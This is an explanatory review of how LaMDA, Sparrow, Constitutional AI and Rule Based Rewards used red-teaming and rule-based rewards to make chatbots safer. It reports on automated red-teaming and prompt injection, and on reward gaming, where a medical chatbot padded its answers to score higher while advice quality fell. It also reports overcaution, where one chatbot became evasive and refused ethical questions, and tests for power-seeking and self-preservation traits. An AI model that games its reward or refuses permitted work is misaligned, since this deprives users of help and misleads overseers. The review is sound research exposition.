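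After each task that involved a harmful rule, participants received a survey on whether the language had affected their well-being more than similar tasks without such language. Participants reported that it had in 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%) for probing, as did 13 of 209 raters (6.2%) for rating finished dialogues. The difference may be because people who probe see the rule before deciding whether to go ahead, but raters have to read the conversation first, so skipping it doesn't fully protect them.

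One participant commented that they felt bad about the negative things they had typed and wanted the researchers to know that they didn't believe what they had written. The developers then changed the instructions to say that they understood this. Another participant pointed out that even being asked to consider a task could be upsetting.

These figures are lower than those from an earlier study of people who labelled toxic text, in which 62.3% reported a larger negative effect than from labelling other text. The difference surprised Sparrow's developers, who suggest that mixing harmful and harmless rules and letting people skip may have helped, but they didn't test this. The two studies also used different tasks and participants, and people who found a topic distressing may have skipped it and never reached the survey. The results therefore don't show whether the caps kept the figures low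 or were stricter than necessary.

LaMDA's participants had less formal protection. The developers warned them that the chatbot might say inappropriate things, let them end a session, and promised not to link what they said to their identities.

### Language models as probers

A language model can write provocations, so nobody has to think up each one or be paid for it. Perez, Huang and colleagues tested this at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, the opening "List of questions to ask someone:" and let it continue until they had half a million different questions. They then put the questions to a chatbot version of Gopher, and a classifier judged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive. For comparison, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, released 38,961 attacks by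 human participants, a large collection for the time.

Most of Gopher's questions did not provoke offensive replies, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward questions that did. This raised the success rate above 40%, but training converged on one successful type of question, and 78% of the results contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?". A weaker version of the same training produced questions that were roughly as varied and effective as the human-written ones in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

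The generated questions also exposed failures that people had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most likely to make one of the chatbot's replies offensive, and 37 appeared nowhere in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. Among the opening questions people wrote, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the first half-million generated questions and at most 19% of those generated after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that the two methods complement each other.

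This method saves labour mainly on writing the provocations. The classifier that labelled the replies was trained on the human labels in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, so it would miss any harm those labels left out, however many questions the model generated. Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of failure. Sparrow's developers adopted the technique, generating questions with the template "List of {A} questions to ask {B}", where A could be a word such as "medical", "legal" or "sexual". They used the questions as extra starting points in reinforcement learning.

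By 2026, developers were training models to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which an attacking model and several defending models learn at the same time. The attacker tries an attack on a defender, revises it based on the result and submits its best version. It earns a reward if the defender fails, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. An attack that stops working no longer earns a reward, which pushes the attacker to find new ones. On scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers had. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6.

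Most of that work concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Whether an attack succeeded is often easy to verify, since a program can check, for example, whether the model deleted a folder. Deciding whether a reply contains a microaggression is much harder, so these results may not apply to rules like Sparrow's.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) is closer to Sparrow's procedure. Its attacker receives a goal in ordinary language, much as Sparrow's participants received a rule, and writes prompts to achieve it. Training improved its attacks even on goals it hadn't seen. A developer who added a rule could in principle start probing for violations right away, though something would still have to judge the replies. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), a third model judges the replies and learns alongside the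 attacker and the defender. The judge's training labels come from "multi-expert majority voting", so the question of how to combine conflicting judgements remains.

### Which failures, and who judged them

LaMDA's participants mostly found common problems, probably in part because any unsafe reply counted, so they had little reason to look beyond the easiest. Thoppilan and colleagues recommend that future projects reward novelty. Assigning rules, as Sparrow's developers did, stops everyone from pursuing the same violation, although participants can still rely on the easiest way to break the rule they are given. Retraining between rounds, as in the Facebook classifier project, gives people more reason to vary their approach because their old methods stop working.

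The number of participants also limits variety. LaMDA's demographic survey for the conversation task covered 106 volunteers and 20 crowdworkers, with some people counted more than once. If those were all the participants, they held more than 60 conversations each on average, and their habits would have shaped much of the data.

The people who held the conversations with LaMDA were also an unusual group: 60% were men, 56% were aged 25 to 34 and 91% had a degree. The 116 people who labelled the replies were more varied, with 34% aged 25 to 34, 77% holding a degree, and 27% Black, compared with 13% of the first group. But they could judge only the replies that the first group had thought to provoke.

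Sparrow's developers accepted only native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree, and 81% of participants were white. Raters practised on five to ten examples with explained answers, and had to pass at least 75% of a set of checks. Such training helps people apply a rule as intended, but it can't supply the experience of groups that are barely present. This is a particular concern for the rule against microaggressions, which are by definition subtle.

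Majority votes add to this problem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that by keeping only test examples on which several people agreed, they may have missed language that offends a minority. The same could happen with LaMDA's labels if only one of a reply's three raters recognised a slur. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a dataset in which many people rate each conversation, and which keeps the full spread of votes along with the raters' age, gender and ethnic group. Developers can then check whether most raters in a particular group reject a reply that most people consider safe, which three ratings per reply are too few to show.

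## Training on the labels and what it changed

LaMDA's developers merged all their labels into one safety score and used it to discard unsafe drafts. Sparrow's developers kept a separate score for every rule and weighed those scores against how much people would like the reply. Violations fell in both projects, but Sparrow's formula can still select a reply that almost certainly breaks a rule.

### LaMDA: a rating written after the reply

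A language model predicts text, so Thoppilan and colleagues wrote the ratings as text. Each training example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of an attribute and a rating. If someone asks "What's up?" and the reply is "not much", the safety example ends with "UNSAFE 0" because the reply is harmless, and the interestingness example ends with "INTERESTING 0" because it is dull. The developers computed the training loss only on the rating, so at this step the model learned to predict raters' judgements rather than to imitate the replies.

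The trained model can then rate a reply that nobody has labelled. The system adds the word "UNSAFE" after the reply and reads off the probability that the next token is 0:

P(0 | conversation, reply, "UNSAFE")

In LaMDA, the network that writes the replies also rates them for safety, a role called the *safety discriminator*. This saves computation because the network has already processed the conversation and the reply, so a rating takes only a few more tokens. One possible drawback is that any gap in what the network has learned can affect both tasks. If it has never learned that a certain phrase is a slur, it might both write the phrase and rate it as safe.

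When a user sends a message, LaMDA drafts several replies. The system removes every draft whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The developers gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well on all their measures. The user sees only the top-ranked draft.

In an invented example, a user asks which share to buy, and one draft reply names a company. The model gives it probabilities of 0.98 for sensible, 0.95 for specific and 0.60 for interesting, for a total of 4.49 when sensible is counted three times. Another draft suggests talking to a financial adviser and gets 0.95, 0.60 and 0.15, for a total of 3.60. The stock tip would rank first on quality alone, but if its predicted safety is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.8, the system removes it before ranking the drafts.

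The developers also used the discriminators to choose more training data. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the 800,000 rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like these. Labels on 48,000 turns therefore determined the content of a dataset about 17 times as large. Any mistakes the discriminators made would also have affected the new data. If they wrongly rated most talk about religion as unsafe, for example, the new data would have contained very little of it.

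Thoppilan and colleagues call the single safety score "a key limitation" of their work. Since all 22 rules share one threshold, a developer can't be stricter about some than about others. The labels also don't record how serious a violation is, so the discriminator learns how likely a reply is to be unsafe but not how bad it would be.

### What happened to LaMDA's safety scores

The developers tested three sizes of model on the 1,458 adversarial turns they had set aside. Each model wrote the next reply, and three raters judged it by the same standard used for the training data.

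| Parameters | Safe replies, pre-trained only | Safe replies, fully tuned | Change in unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% | 15.2% to 6.2% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% | 12.5% to 6.5% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% | 12.0% to 4.8% |

Tuning cut the share of unsafe replies by about half in the mid-sized model and by about 60% in the other two. Size had much less effect. The smallest model with tuning was safer than the largest without it, although the largest has almost 70 times as many parameters. Thoppilan and colleagues expected this, because a larger model also predicts the unsafe parts of its pre-training text better.

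With about 1,458 replies per model, each score has a standard error of between half a point and one point, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. That includes the 8-billion model's apparent disadvantage after tuning. The gains from tuning are much larger than the standard error.

Full tuning included a stage that taught LaMDA to use a search system and cite sources. The largest model had already reached 94.6% before that stage, so nearly all of the improvement came from the tuning for safety and quality. That tuning combined filtering, ranking and the 800,000 selected turns, and the published scores don't separate their effects. LaMDA may have learned to write fewer unsafe drafts, or it may have written nearly as many as before and the filter removed them. Anyone who wanted to reuse the model without the filter would need to know which of these happened.

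A chatbot can also become safer by becoming useless. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a simple program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scores 70% on sensibleness and would presumably do very well on safety. After training, the share of specific replies from the largest LaMDA model in ordinary conversations rose from 49.8% to 79%, and the share of interesting ones rose from 15.8% to 25.7%. These figures suggest that the model didn't become blander in general, but they don't test for over-refusal, because the conversations weren't chosen to resemble forbidden requests.

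In one published conversation, a user asks the tuned LaMDA model for Ford's share price, gets it, and asks whether to buy. LaMDA suggests consulting a financial adviser. The user insists several times, ending with "doooooo it", but LaMDA keeps declining and offers to search for something else. The developers chose this example, and the user only repeats the request, so it provides little evidence of how the model would respond to a cleverer request for the same tip.

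Thoppilan and colleagues write that tuning can improve safety "on average", but that future work has to deal with the "long tail" of inappropriate replies, meaning the many kinds that each occur rarely. A test of 1,458 adversarial turns can easily miss them. If a model gave a particular kind of dangerous reply once in every 5,000 such turns, there would be about a 75% chance that the test contained no example of it. People who were told to write safe replies to the same conversations did considerably better than LaMDA.

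### Sparrow: a yes/no question for every rule

Sparrow's rule reward model is also a language model. Its developers fine-tuned Chinchilla to answer yes or no to whether a dialogue breaks a given rule, and the probability of "no" can serve as the reply's score on that rule. The rule's text is part of the input each time, so scoring one draft on 23 rules takes 23 questions. LaMDA's discriminator isn't given the text of any rule, so its parameters have to encode all 22 as a single concept of what is unsafe.

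The developers trained the preference reward model separately. Participants compared several answers to the same message, some with evidence from a web search and some without. According to DeepMind, these comparisons also let the model determine when an answer should include evidence.

For supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained Chinchilla to imitate the collected dialogues that participants had preferred and judged to follow the rules. This gave reinforcement learning a better starting point than a hand-written prompt.

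For reranking, Sparrow drafts eight replies to each message, half of them after a web search, and the system shows the one with the highest value of

score = [e^R_pref / (e^R_pref + e^AVG)] × (R_1 × R_2 × … × R_n)^(1/n)

R_pref is the draft's score from the preference reward model, and AVG is an average preference score used as a reference point. R_1 to R_n are the draft's scores on the n rules, where 1 means the classifier rates compliance as certain and 0 means it rates a violation as certain. The constant e is about 2.718.

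The part in square brackets, the preference factor, estimates how often people would prefer this draft to an average one. It uses the standard formula for raters' choices, with an average reply as the alternative. A draft with an average score gets 0.50, and a draft one point above average gets 0.73. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule scores, which is the nth root of the product of all n scores. If every rule score is 0.95, the geometric mean is also 0.95.

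### How an average dilutes a violation

The geometric mean handles a list of rules differently from LaMDA's threshold. Suppose Sparrow has two drafts, with invented scores. Draft A is more appealing, with a preference factor of 0.73, and scores 0.95 on every rule except one, where it scores 0.20, meaning the classifier is 80% sure that A breaks that rule. Draft B has a preference factor of 0.50 and scores 0.95 on every rule.

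| Number of rules | Draft A | Draft B | Shown to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 × 0.565 = 0.413 | 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 | B |
| 23 | 0.73 × 0.888 = 0.648 | 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475 | A |

The quality of each draft is the same in both rows. The only change is that the list contains 20 more rules, which both drafts follow. Those rules are unrelated to the violation, but they raise A's average from 0.565 to 0.888, so A wins. With these numbers, the result flips once the list has five rules.

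Even if the classifier were 99.9% sure that draft A broke the rule, and so gave it 0.001 on that rule, A's total with 23 rules would still be about 0.51, ahead of B. A score of exactly zero would eliminate the draft, but classifiers rarely give one.

This dilution follows from the formula, but the formula doesn't show how often it affected Sparrow's replies. If the appealing draft breaks a rule, another of the eight drafts may be almost as appealing and break none. Raters may also dislike many violations, which would lower the preference factor along with the rule score. Dilution is most dangerous when people like the forbidden reply, as they may well like a confident stock tip.

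*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), by researchers at the University of Chicago, Google and Stanford, helps explain what the root does. It describes a way to combine several reward models when a reply should be good in every respect. The method subtracts a reference value from each reward, turns the result into a probability with the same S-shaped formula, takes the logarithm, and adds up the logarithms. This amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects the probability that the reply is good on all the properties at once. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, this did substantially better than combining the raw rewards.

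Sparrow's preference factor already has this form, and so does the product of its rule scores before the developers take the root. Without the root, B would have beaten A by a factor of 3.25 however many rules there were, because scores that both drafts share would cancel.

One argument for the root, though, is that small errors add up without it. If two drafts break no rules, but one scores 0.95 on all 23 and the other 0.93, the plain product is 1.63 times higher for the first. That is more than the whole difference in preference between A and B. A classifier that scored drafts on one topic slightly too low could therefore outweigh a clear preference for the better answer. The root prevents this by shrinking the influence of every rule, including the one that matters.

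Another solution is to treat some rules as conditions a reply must meet. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, does this for models that answer questions about images. It marks each criterion as essential or additional. If a reply scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or gets only partial credit on two or more, its whole reward becomes zero. If the rule Draft A broke were essential, the draft would get no reward, however many other rules it followed.

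Their models outscored ones trained only on checkable final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 tests. The method changed several things besides the zero rule, and the tests cover mathematics, charts and documents, so the gain isn't evidence about safety rules. Such a scheme also depends heavily on accurate classifiers. If each of 23 essential rules had a 5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 69% of good replies would get a reward of zero. False alarms probably cluster in practice, which would lower the figure, but a chatbot trained this way could still learn to avoid many harmless topics. LaMDA applies only one test to each draft, with a single threshold, so its false alarms don't accumulate across rules.

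Treating rules equally in the formula doesn't guarantee that they have equal influence, either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly tell satisfied criteria from unsatisfied ones and still leave a larger gap between their scores for some criteria than for others. For example, the score from Sparrow's classifier might drop from 0.98 to 0.05 when the model claims to have feelings, a rule with roughly 1,760 recorded violations, but only from 0.95 to 0.60 for sexual aggression, which had about 37. Both judgements would be correct, but the first would move the average much further. Whether Sparrow's scores differed like this is unknown. If they did, the rules with the least data would also have had the weakest effect on which reply the user saw.

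### Turning the scores into a reward

Reranking can only choose among the drafts that Sparrow happens to write, while reinforcement learning changes what it writes. Training treated each message as a separate attempt with its own reward. In simplified form, the reward for a reply was

R(s | c) = R_pref(s | c) + R_rule(s | c) − penalties

where c is the conversation so far, s is the new reply, R_pref is the preference reward model's score and R_rule combines the rule reward model's scores. The penalties discouraged long replies and badly formatted ones, and a program could calculate them without any reward model.

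The chatbot learns only from the situations it meets, so the choice of conversations matters as much as the reward. If every conversation started with a polite question about photosynthesis, nearly all replies would follow the rules, their rule scores would be almost identical, and there would be little to learn from them. Sparrow's developers mixed four kinds of conversation:

- questions from ELI5, a dataset based on a forum where people ask for simple explanations
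- conversations between participants and earlier versions of Sparrow, including adversarial ones, cut off at random points so that the chatbot had to continue them
- provocative questions that a language model had generated
- conversations that Sparrow continued by itself during training, writing the user's messages as well as its own

The last kind let the chatbot practise dealing with the consequences of its own replies. A slightly careless answer could become the start of a conversation in which the rules were harder to follow.

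The reward is a sum, so a high preference score can offset a low rule score, as in reranking. This may be more serious in training, which pushes the model toward replies that exploit the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, shows how severe this exploitation can be. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using a checklist of criteria for each question. Another model checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results.

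The trained model's score on checklists of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The researchers also scored replies against criteria written by doctors and not used in training, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly. The score on those criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

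The researchers' explanation is that some points are easier to earn than others. Working out how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning, which a small model often gets wrong, while a reminder to drink water takes none and can earn as much. They checked the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Mentioning one more item from the checklist raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

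The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the reward combined them. When they grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the reply met every criterion in it, the score on the doctors' criteria recovered from 26.0 to 34.9. Shortening the replies by 42% raised it only to 27.1, and weighting the criteria differently didn't help. This is fairly strong evidence that adding up the scores caused part of the damage. It didn't cause all of it, since even their best method reached only 36.8, far below the untrained model.

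The comparison with Sparrow has limits. A medical checklist mostly lists things a reply should contain, so a model can collect points by writing more. Sparrow's rules mostly forbid things, so a longer reply earns no extra credit for following them and has more chances to break one. In Sparrow's reward, compensation for a broken rule would come mainly from the preference score, if training produced replies that raters liked enough to outweigh the penalty. The medical study also used a language model as its judge and single questions instead of conversations. In a separate experiment on creative and other writing, the same additive reward improved the replies.

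### How often people could still break Sparrow

After training, participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The developers measured this on the first 18 of their 23 rules, using the full system, which combined reinforcement learning with reranking.

DeepMind writes that the original dialogue model broke the rules "roughly 3x more often" than Sparrow. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary of the research for a general audience, gives that model's rate as 20%, which is 2.5 times Sparrow's. DeepMind may have rounded 2.5 up to 3, but 2.5 is the better figure to use.

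Sparrow's fall from 20% to 8% is a reduction of 60%, the same as the fall in the largest LaMDA model's unsafe replies, from 12.0% to 4.8%. This doesn't show that the two methods worked equally well, because the tests, starting models and raters all differed. LaMDA's test counted single replies to recorded conversations and checked each against every rule. Sparrow's test counted whole conversations with a live participant, who could change tactics after a refusal but was trying to make it break one particular rule.

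Sparrow's test is the more realistic of the two, because people could adapt to the model they were attacking. But they tried to make it break rules the developers had trained it to follow, and they came from the same kind of participant pool as the people who supplied the training data. The result is good evidence of how the model handles new conversations under those rules. It is weaker evidence of how the model handles new styles of attack, because nobody controlled how far the participants' methods differed from those in training.

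*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* includes an *ablation*, an experiment that varies the parts of a training method to see what each contributes. The baseline is reinforcement learning that rewards only preference and uses only ordinary questions and conversations with people. Adding the rule rewards and the generated provocations lowered the violation rate, and the developers credit the two additions together. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from scoring the rules, because training on more provocations might reduce violations even with a cruder reward.

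The rule rewards also didn't stop Sparrow from answering factual questions. According to *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, participants judged 78% of its answers plausible and supported by the evidence it cited, compared with 61% for the baseline. As with LaMDA, that comparison covers ordinary questions, so it can't rule out over-refusal on sensitive ones. Fine-tuning slightly worsened some measures of bias.

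### Five rules that did not improve

Sparrow's training made most rules harder to break, but had no substantial effect on five: those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. One explanation the developers give is that they had collected less data for some of these rules.

Their own count of ratings supports this only in part:

| Rule | Ratings | Among the five that did not improve |
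|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,168 | Yes |
| Legal advice | 1,022 | Yes |
| Threats | 517 | No |
| Sexual aggression | 284 | No |

Medical advice had more than twice as many ratings as threats and about four times as many as sexual aggression. The number of recorded violations, which might matter more than the number of ratings, doesn't support the explanation either. For every rule in the group on misinformation and advice, at least 8% of ratings recorded a violation, so medical advice had at least 93 violations, about twice the 47 for threats.

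Lack of data is a more plausible explanation for the other three. The rules on stereotypes and microaggressions had 1,061 ratings combined, and the rule on insults is in the group with the fewest ratings per rule. Even for these three, it can't be the full explanation, because the rules on threats and sexual aggression are in the same group as the rule on insults and aren't among the five.

How much data a rule needs probably depends on how hard its boundary is to learn. A threat is usually recognisable from its wording. Under the medical rule, two replies can contain the same facts about a drug and differ only in whether they tell this user to take it. Web search could make this distinction harder to learn, since many health pages give direct advice and Sparrow often copies the wording of the pages it cites. Raters may also disagree about microaggressions, which would make those labels noisier.

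The preference score and the rule score may also have conflicted. Few people would prefer a threatening reply, so both scores discourage threats. But someone who describes a rash and asks what to do may well prefer a direct answer over being told to see a doctor. The preference score would then favour breaking the medical rule, and a formula that averages over many rules would give that rule little weight to counter it. However, a request for financial advice should create the same conflict, and the financial rule isn't among the five. The developers could have tested this explanation by retraining Sparrow with a much larger weight on the medical rule and probing it again.

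## Experiments comparing separate rules with a general standard

Sparrow's training changed several things at once, so its results can't show whether a list of separate rules works better than a single instruction to avoid harm. The developers ran a smaller experiment on this, and researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and several universities have since run others. On the whole, specific rules produce more consistent labels and give developers finer control, but general ones can cover harms that a list leaves out.

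### Sparrow: specific rules against one rule about harm

Sparrow's developers collected 1,078 conversations with the baseline model. In 538 of them, participants tried to make it break one specific rule. In the other 540, they targeted a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful", and their instructions listed the specific harm rules as examples. For each conversation, the developers randomly chose either the usual prompt or a less safe one that made violations easier to provoke.

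Two raters then judged each conversation against each rule, including the general one. No rater considered more than five rules per conversation. Normally nobody checks a Sparrow conversation against the whole list, so without this step the developers would have missed violations that participants weren't trying to elicit.

People who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than people who targeted harm in general. The difference was especially clear for financial advice. The instructions included it as an example, but people who were asked to provoke harm in general seemed less likely to think of it. A classifier can learn only from violations that somebody provokes, so a project with a single broad rule might have collected very few examples of financial advice.

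The general rule also had an advantage, since it exposed some harms that were not on the list of specific harms. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* reports such harms in at least 19 of the 566 conversations that targeted the general rule. Elsewhere the paper gives the total as 540, but the share is about 3.5% either way. All 19 involved misinformation or information hazards, such as leaking private data. The participants could see the list, which may have steered them towards listed harms, so people without it might have found more unlisted ones.

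The developers also compared how well raters agreed on the specific rules and on the general rule for the same conversations. To do this, they merged the ratings on specific rules into one judgement of whether the model had broken any of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the specific rules scored 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and the general rule 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46). The intervals don't overlap, but agreement on the specific rules was still far from perfect. The two figures also aren't fully comparable, because a merged judgement may combine answers from several people, while a judgement on the general rule comes from one.

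Finally, the developers trained two classifiers to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. They trained both on 70% of the 538 conversations that targeted specific rules and tested them on the rest. The general classifier's labels showed only whether each conversation broke some rule. The other classifier, a rule reward model, learned from separate labels for each rule, and its score for a conversation was the highest violation probability it gave for any rule.

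| Training data | Rule reward model | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of it | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The scores are AUC (area under the curve) values. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen conversation with a violation a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The rule reward model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. This is a considerable advantage because each extra example requires someone to write or read abuse.

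One likely reason is that the rule reward model got more information from each conversation, since it was trained on which rules the dialogue model had broken and which it had followed.

However, the classifiers also differed in how they gave their answers. The rule reward model answered yes or no in words, which is close to what a language model already does, while the general classifier had a newly trained output layer that returned a number. The developers chose the yes/no format partly because it works well with little data, so some of the gap may come from the format rather than the rules. They could have separated the two effects by testing a third classifier that answered yes or no to whether the conversation was harmful. The test set also had only about 160 conversations, so each score is uncertain by roughly 0.03 or 0.04.

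The general classifier had an advantage in this comparison because its labels came from the ratings on specific rules, whereas a real project with one broad rule would have had to use the less consistent ratings. It also had a disadvantage because the test counted only listed harms as violations, so flagging an unlisted harm would have counted as a mistake.

### Constitutional AI: a model applies the principles

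Training Sparrow required thousands of human judgements on its rules. In the same year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead of people to apply the written standard in *Constitutional AI*. They used 16 principles, many of them general and similar to one another. Under one principle, the model picks the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

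The first of the method's two stages starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which will often assist with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. The researchers then ask the chatbot to point out what is harmful in its reply, and it answers that hacking is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. Next, they ask it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against hacking. They go through both steps four times per request, drawing one of the 16 principles at random each time, and fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten replies.

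In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each harmful request. Another language model, the feedback model, reads both replies and one randomly chosen principle, then estimates the probability that each reply is better. A preference reward model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, with no human labels for harm. Reinforcement learning then trains the fine-tuned model on the reward model's scores.

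Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than chatbots trained with human ratings of harm, and it was almost never evasive. The evaluation favoured it somewhat, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, while the other chatbots were trained on human ratings collected when evasive replies scored well.

Bai and colleagues also varied the number of principles used for the rewriting and found that adding more had no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten replies were. This is compatible with Sparrow's results, because the experiment varied the length of the list and not how specific it was. If many of the 16 principles overlap, adding more of them shouldn't change much. The harmlessness score was also a single overall number, so it couldn't show whether an extra principle had improved one particular kind of reply. The researchers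 expected a longer list to produce more varied replies, which would help the second stage, but they didn't measure this.

Because the principle is drawn at random, the feedback model may compare two replies about wifi hacking using a principle on a different subject. In Sparrow's method, the rule reward model checks every rule each time, so a relevant rule always affects the result.

### Specific traits against the good of humanity

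Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, ran a cleaner test of specificity. They chose five traits that a chatbot might express and that could be worrying in a more capable system: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire to copy itself, a preference for taking risks, and insistence on an identity of its own. For each trait, they wrote four principles, along with questions that tended to elicit the trait.

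A chatbot wrote two answers to each question, and a feedback model picked one using a principle for that trait. The researchers trained a preference reward model on these choices. They then had the feedback model choose again between the same pairs of answers using principles about the good of humanity, such as picking the reply that someone "who deeply loves humanity" would prefer. They trained a second reward model on the new choices. The two reward models differ only in the principles behind their training data, so this is the best-controlled comparison of specific and general standards described here.

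The researchers tested both reward models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions each. A model passed a question if it scored a harmless answer above a risky one, such as "no" above "yes" for whether the chatbot would want to shape world politics to suit its own goals. The model trained on specific principles did slightly better on average. The general principles did nearly as well for some traits, but for the desire for a separate identity they led to the right choice only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to what is good for humanity. A feedback model that has to infer the connection may fail to do so.

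The order was reversed on ordinary harmful replies, with the reward model trained on general principles more accurate than the one trained on specific principles. Neither model had trained on examples chosen for this kind of harm. The test had 500 pairs of replies, and four crowdworkers had agreed on which reply in each pair was less harmful. Among the models trained on specific principles, the larger ones also lost accuracy on this test as they got better at spotting the five traits. This is fairly direct evidence that specific principles can make a reward model better at judging the behaviors they cover but worse at judging other harms.

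A third reward model used the same general principles but trained on 97,706 questions about a much wider range of traits. It detected ordinary harm even better than a reward model of the same size trained on human ratings of harm. Broadening the questions therefore helped too, separately from broadening the principles.

The researchers also used these methods to train chatbots, one of which learned from the general principles and from human ratings of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it as helpful as a Constitutional AI chatbot and nearly as harmless, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. This comparison isolates the effect of the principles less well, because the two chatbots' reward models had also learned from different questions. A chatbot trained without the helpfulness ratings became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. For example, it refused to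 give advice on "complex ethical or strategic questions" and told users to ask human experts instead.

In this study, three of the nine phrasings of the general standard mention the AI's own interests, goals or desires, which makes the standard slightly less general than it sounds. Those phrasings refer fairly directly to several of the tested traits, such as wanting power. A principle based only on which reply is better for people might have done worse on those traits.

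The general principles also worked well only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. At 52 billion, reward models trained on these principles were much worse at recognising the traits, though even the smaller ones were fairly good at detecting ordinary harm. Performance with specific principles jumped similarly over the same range of sizes. Developers now have far more capable models, so this limit probably matters less than it did in 2023.

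Kundu and colleagues think the "potentially huge problem" with their approach is that the AI decides what the good of humanity means. Its answer depends on its pre-training data and would probably differ between languages and periods. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares these methods with the law, likewise argues that a vague principle applies to more situations, but people can't easily tell in advance how the model will apply it. Someone who objects to a rule against financial advice can read the rule and dispute it, but there is no such text to dispute if a model decides that the good of humanity rules out a certain opinion about religion.

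### Rule Based Rewards: the grader answers yes or no

OpenAI researchers, by contrast, made the standard more detailed. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the feedback model too much discretion. A company may want its chatbot to refuse certain requests in a particular way, such as with a short apology and no lecture.

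They therefore split the desired behaviour into *propositions*, statements about a reply that are either true or false. For example, the reply contains an apology, criticises the user, or provides at least part of what the user asked for. The researchers found that language models judge single propositions more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

The method first sorts requests into those the chatbot should refuse, those it should decline with empathy (such as messages about self-harm) and those it should answer. Each kind has its own rules about which propositions should be true. A language model called the grader then reads each reply and estimates the probability that each proposition holds. The total reward for a reply c to a prompt p is

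R_total(p, c) = R_help(p, c) + w_1 × φ_1(p, c) + … + w_N × φ_N(p, c)

R_help is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the φ values are the grader's probabilities, and the others combine several of those probabilities into categories such as "ideal". Each w is a weight that determines how much the corresponding φ value counts and in which direction.

The table below uses invented numbers for a request that the chatbot should refuse. The weights are +1 for refusing, −1 for criticising the user and −4 for providing what the user asked for.

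| Reply | Refuses | Criticises | Provides | Helpfulness reward | Reward from rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.00 | −0.15 | 0.85 |
| Full answer | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 3.00 | −3.75 | −0.75 |

On helpfulness alone, the full answer would win easily. The rules put the three replies in the intended order.

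The researchers didn't choose the weights by hand. They had a model write four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights so that better replies got higher total rewards. For each pair of replies, the penalty during fitting is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse reply) − R_total(better reply))

The penalty is zero when the better reply leads by at least one point. In the table, the polite refusal leads the lecture by only 0.85, so the penalty is 0.15, and fitting would make criticism count slightly more. Sparrow's formula, by contrast, averages over all the rules, so a serious violation can have little effect on the score if the reply follows the other rules. Fitting the weights makes this less likely, at least for the kinds of replies in the fitting data.

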